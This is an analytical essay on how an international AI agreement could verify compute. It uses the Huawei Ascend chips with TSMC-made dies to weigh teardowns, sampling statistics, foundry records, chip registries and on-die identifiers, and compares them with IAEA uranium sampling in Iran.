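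Under some proposals, a verifier would need to catch much smaller leaks than this one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, or about twenty 910Cs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running an existing model takes relatively few chips. To be confident about what models were being used for, a verifier would therefore have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters.

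A verifier could also watch the wrong plants. The website If Anyone Builds It, which publishes a draft treaty, argues that chip production would be relatively easy to monitor. It says most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which perhaps only two or three plants can run. Monitors who concentrated on those plants would have missed the Ascend die, which TSMC made at 7 nm.

#### Where physical examination comes in

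In Shavit's scheme, an inspector examines a chip without taking it apart, confirming its serial number, reading its activity logs and looking for signs of tampering. Scher and Thiergart's inspectors mainly count chips.

Baker and colleagues propose cutting open a random sample of chips. A laboratory would remove and scan the layers, then compare the circuit with the design the maker had disclosed, to find hardware Trojans, which are hidden changes that could disable the monitoring or falsify its results. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies of the same chip, each down to a different layer. This is faster but destroys more chips.

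They would also use scanning to catch a designer who lies about a chip's speed. The laboratory would work out from the circuit how many operations the chip performs per clock cycle and measure the clock speed separately, for example from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. This check could have exposed a false performance figure for Sophgo's order. But it requires a working chip, so TSMC couldn't have done it before making the first batch.

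None of these methods uses teardowns to identify a chip's foundry, and Koopmanschap and Barten's lists of measures have no category for dismantling chips. This is understandable, because a chip with a reliable record from foundry to data centre doesn't need a teardown to establish its origin. But a new verifier would start with millions of chips that have no such record. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips would be a challenge, and a teardown can supply at least part of a chip's missing history.

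### How many chips to open

If a share p of a country's AI chips contain diverted dies, an examiner who opens n chips chosen at random will find at least one with this probability:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To reach a confidence level c, the examiner needs:

n ≥ ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Share of chips with diverted dies | Chips needed for 95% confidence | Chips needed for 99% confidence |
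|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The size of the country's stock hardly affects these numbers, as long as the sample is a small part of it. But one in a hundred is 1,000 chips in a stock of 100,000 and 100,000 chips in a stock of ten million. To detect a diversion of 10,000 chips among ten million, the examiner would have to open about 3,000.

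The chips would be affordable. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, 299 chips would cost about $9 million and 2,995 would cost about $90 million. Laboratory time may be scarcer. TechInsights spent 24 hours on its first answer about the Mate 60 Pro. At that rate, a laboratory working on one chip at a time would need about ten months for 299 chips.

Destroying chips becomes impractical for routine inspections on a large scale. Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to check to catch a forbidden training run. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

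s ≥ [ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fM)))] × M ÷ T

Here s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period of M days, q is the share of chips that took part in the run, and T is the length of the run in days. Each chip saves a snapshot of its memory at random moments, on average f times a day. The chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period is 1 − e^(−fM). With an average of one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, that chance is 95%, so the part in square brackets gives nearly the same answer as the simple formula.

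Shavit applies this to a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. If each check destroyed a $30,000 chip, the chips alone would cost about $7 billion a year.

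#### Errors

The formula holds only if the examiner never makes a mistake. An examiner who recognises only four in five diverted dies would need to test 373 chips instead of 299 to detect diversion at a rate of one chip in a hundred. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the laboratory wrongly called 1% of clean chips diverted, testing 299 chips from a country that had diverted none would have a 95% chance of producing at least one false accusation.

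The laboratory could remove most random errors by measuring each suspicious die again in other places, but this would not correct errors caused by a wrong reference. A verifier would therefore need a measured error rate before accusing a state based on a few chips, and that rate is still missing for 7 nm.

#### Why bought samples are not random

Chips bought together may come from the same production batch, so a large sample may be little better at detecting diversion than a small one. Suppose a laboratory makes ten purchases of 30 chips, each from a single batch that is either entirely diverted or entirely clean. If one batch in a hundred is diverted, the laboratory has about a 10% chance of finding a diverted chip, the same as if it had bought one chip per purchase. The simple formula would give 95% for 300 chips.

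The chips on sale may also contain no diverted dies. If a state kept all its diverted dies for a secret data centre, a verifier would find none, however many chips it bought and opened. Huawei put TSMC dies into cards that outsiders managed to obtain, but a state that expected a verifier to buy samples would probably be more careful.

To draw a random sample, the verifier needs a list of chips and the right to choose from it. Such a list would leave out undeclared chips, but the verifier could test whether the declared ones were made where the owner said. If Huawei had declared its Ascends as SMIC-made and half of them contained TSMC dies, tearing down five random chips would probably have exposed the false declaration.

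### Getting hold of the chips

Outside an agreement, a laboratory has to buy chips or get them from someone else. China made it harder for TechInsights to get chips on 9 October 2025, when it banned dealings with the firm six days after Bloomberg made the 910C findings public.

TechInsights was one of 14 foreign entities that China added to its Unreliable Entity List that day, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025). The listing bars them from trade with China and from new investments there. The ban on dealings with them explicitly covers the transmission of data and sensitive information. A Chinese dealer therefore can't legally sell TechInsights an Ascend card, and an engineer in China can't legally send it photographs of one.

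The timing suggests that the listing was retaliation for the teardown, and MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) interprets it that way. But China also tightened its export controls on rare earths around the same time, and the other companies it listed included drone businesses, as Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) reports. So the listing may have been partly a move in the wider trade dispute.

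In November 2025, China lifted or suspended similar measures against American entities that it had listed in March and April, according to Akin's *New Updates for 05-Nov-2025* (2025). That easing didn't cover TechInsights, a Canadian firm listed in October. The measure against TechInsights also covers nine of its subsidiaries, and the Global Trade Alert database records no end date for it.

The ban hasn't stopped TechInsights from examining Chinese chips such as the Kirin 9030 and the Enflame S60. It may be one reason no one has published a teardown of the Ascend 950PR, which is harder to buy than a phone. But that chip is also new, and some teardowns never become public.

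A laboratory could still buy Chinese cards through a dealer in another country, much as Huawei used an intermediary to get dies from TSMC. It would then know less about where the cards had been, and China could dispute that they were genuine. Other sources of information are becoming scarcer too. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) reports that China's semiconductor industry association told its members in 2024 to be careful when talking to foreigners.

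An agreement could solve much of the access problem by letting inspectors choose chips at declared sites. States might resist, because a full teardown reveals a chip's design as well as its foundry. Shavit suggests removing parts such as storage before inspecting the chips at a neutral site. The laboratory could also make only the few measurements that identify the foundry.

Destruction also makes the findings harder to prove, because nobody can re-examine the part that the laboratory has cut away. The verifier could take chips in pairs from the same batch and keep one of each pair sealed, so that the accused state or another laboratory could test it later.

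### Delay and domestic chips

A teardown can begin only after the chip is made, packaged and put into a product that the laboratory can get. If TSMC delivered the Ascend dies at an even rate from January 2023 to October 2024, a teardown six months earlier could have kept roughly 550,000 to 800,000 of them from reaching Huawei.

Stockpiling can make the delay much longer. Huawei's Qingyun laptop, for example, went on sale about three years after its TSMC-made processor was packaged. A state could likewise hold back diverted AI chips until it had enough to train a large model.

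How much this delay matters depends on what the agreement is for. Late evidence can still support a penalty, help close a supply route and correct estimates of a country's computing power, and the 910B teardown led to at least the last two. It is much less useful against a state that needs only a few months to finish a forbidden training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes letting existing chips stay in use and concedes that a country breaking the agreement might then be able to move quickly.

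A teardown also can't show that a domestically made chip breaks an agreement. A TSMC die in a new 910B was suspicious in itself because of the rules against supplying Huawei. If the die had come from SMIC, the teardown would have confirmed what everyone already believed. Under an AI agreement, the SMIC die might still belong to an undeclared chip, but its fins and gates wouldn't show whether the owner had declared the chip.

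A teardown can still be useful when it shows that a chip was made domestically. *Innovation under Pressure* mentions rumours in late 2025 that chips credited to a new 5 nm-class process at SMIC actually came from TSMC through third parties. It says no clear teardown of such an SMIC chip existed in early 2026. This overlooks TechInsights' teardown of the Kirin 9030, which had already identified SMIC's N+3 process. That teardown ruled out a hidden supply from TSMC, at least for that chip.

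A teardown could reveal an undeclared chip plant. Huawei is building its own plants in Shenzhen, which may reach 7 nm production in 2026, according to *Innovation under Pressure*. If Huawei developed its own process for them, an examiner would probably notice that their dies matched no known process, unless Huawei had copied SMIC's closely. But a foundry can run one process at several plants, so matching a die to a process doesn't establish which plant made it.

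### Alternatives to cutting chips open

#### Foundry order records

TSMC's records contained most of what outsiders wanted to know about the Ascend dies. Huawei would not have appeared in them as the buyer, but an inspector with access to them in 2023 could have noticed the size of Sophgo's order and asked to see the processors.

The inspector might even have found the connection to Huawei before TechInsights did. Photographs of the 910B's die were public before the October 2024 teardown, and anyone who could compare them with the layouts at TSMC would have had a good chance of finding Sophgo's order. This assumes that the photographed die was either TSMC's version or an SMIC version that looked much the same.

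Records can also show when a foundry made a die and how many it made, which a teardown can't. The main objection to sharing them is confidentiality, but inspectors could learn a lot from only the customer's name, the process, the die area, the number of wafers and the packaging company. If they needed to compare layouts, they could do it on TSMC's premises and take away only the result.

A foundry that was itself cheating could falsify its records, so Shavit suggests continuous video monitoring of key machines, which would let inspectors check the number of wafers independently.

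#### Registries

A registry would have made it much easier to catch Sophgo, because inspectors would have needed nothing from Huawei. Suppose the dies had been made into numbered chips registered to Sophgo, and Sophgo had secretly passed on half of them. If inspectors had asked to see ten chosen at random, the chance that Sophgo still had all ten would have been 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If Sophgo had passed on every chip, it would have failed at the first request.

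However, the Ascend dies may have left Sophgo's control before anyone made them into finished chips. At that stage the registry would have to rely on counts of wafers and dies, and the holder could hide good dies by reporting them as scrap. If 49% of the dies worked but the packaging company reported 40%, it could divert 18% of the good ones, or more than 500,000 out of 2.9 million. Inspectors could demand the scrapped dies back, count them and test a sample to see whether they were faulty.

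A dishonest owner might also put the right number on a dummy chip. Tearing down a few of the registered chips would be a useful supplement because it would show whether they contained the right die.

Checks on customers are easier to introduce than a worldwide registry. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends stronger checks, partly to detect concealed ownership. These might help against a shell company, but they would probably not have exposed Sophgo, which has its own products and no publicly known ownership link to Huawei.

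#### Identifiers in the chip

A mask prints the same pattern on every die, so a number unique to each die usually has to be added afterwards, for example by blowing tiny fuses. This often happens during testing, which may take place at a company the customer chose. In the Ascend case, Huawei or its intermediary could have left the number out or changed it.

If TSMC had been required to give each die a permanent number before it left the plant, anyone who obtained a 910B could have read the number, perhaps without damaging the chip, and looked up the order and production date in a directory. Outsiders would still have needed a card, but they would not have needed an electron microscope or had to wait for TSMC to find a match.

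Chips can also help prove their location. In the method IAPS describes, a chip answers messages from trusted servers, and the response times show roughly how far away it is. Scher and Thiergart warn that this depends on a private key stored in the chip, and that another device can answer in the chip's place if somebody extracts the key. They estimate that sufficiently secure chips are at least two years away.

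Location checks would have shown almost nothing about the Ascend dies. A bare die can't answer messages, and IAPS notes that the method gives little information about chips in transit or in warehouses. Once the dies were in working accelerators, Huawei controlled the software and could have left out the location-check function.

### A comparison with uranium traces in Iran

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar question about origin. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share for use in reactors or weapons. The centrifuges that enrich uranium can leave behind microscopic particles, which inspectors collect to measure how enriched they are.

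Iran told the IAEA that it had tested its centrifuges only in simulations, without nuclear material. The agency asked to visit a Kalaye Electric Company workshop and take samples there (IAEA 2003). Meanwhile, samples from the enrichment plant at Natanz contained highly enriched uranium. On 11 June 2003, inspectors told Iran that this was inconsistent with its declarations, according to another IAEA report (2003). Samples taken at Kalaye in August contained both highly enriched and low-enriched uranium particles, the IAEA reported that November.

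Iran blamed contaminated imported parts, the Arms Control Association writes. To test this, the inspectors needed uranium from the suspected source. In March 2004, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that they were asking Pakistan for samples from its enrichment plants. The Los Angeles Times' *Findings Back Tehran’s Denials on Uranium* reported that by that August they had traced some of the particles to Pakistan, but not hundreds of other samples.

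Dawn later reported that Pakistan sent centrifuge parts to the agency's headquarters in Vienna in May 2005. That August, a diplomat told the Associated Press that tests had linked the highly enriched uranium to imported equipment rather than to enrichment in Iran (AP's *Nuclear agency tests support Iranian claims*).

In both the Iranian and Ascend cases, a physical trace contradicted what people had been told, but the supplier's cooperation was needed to explain it. Inspectors took their first samples at Natanz in March 2003. They put the contradiction to Iran about three months later, but needed more than two years to identify the uranium's source with reasonable confidence. TSMC, which had the die's exact layout on file and a strong reason to look, connected the Ascend die with a customer within two days of the teardown report's release. If the supplier had been a foundry in a state that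 refused to help, the origin of the order might have remained unknown for years.

Both investigations also corrected beliefs about what a country could make for itself. The finding of foreign origin supported Iran's claim that it had not produced the highly enriched uranium, but in Huawei's case it was the evidence of a breach.

The comparison fails when a state hides the evidence. Uranium particles can survive a clean-up. Iran bulldozed its Lavisan-Shian site before the IAEA could visit, but inspectors still found particles enriched to 36% and 54% on vacuum equipment that had been stored there (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). An AI chip leaves no comparable residue. If a state removes its servers before an inspection, the cooling and power equipment may show that a data centre was there, but not which chips it held.

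A die carries far more information than a uranium particle because it contains a complete circuit that a foundry can match to a single order, while an enrichment level may fit several sources. But even a microscopic amount of highly enriched uranium is alarming in a country that has declared none, whereas AI chips are ordinary commercial goods that exist in the millions. One undeclared chip poses little danger. A verifier needs to know whether there are ten or 100,000 more like it, and for that it needs the foundry's wafer counts.
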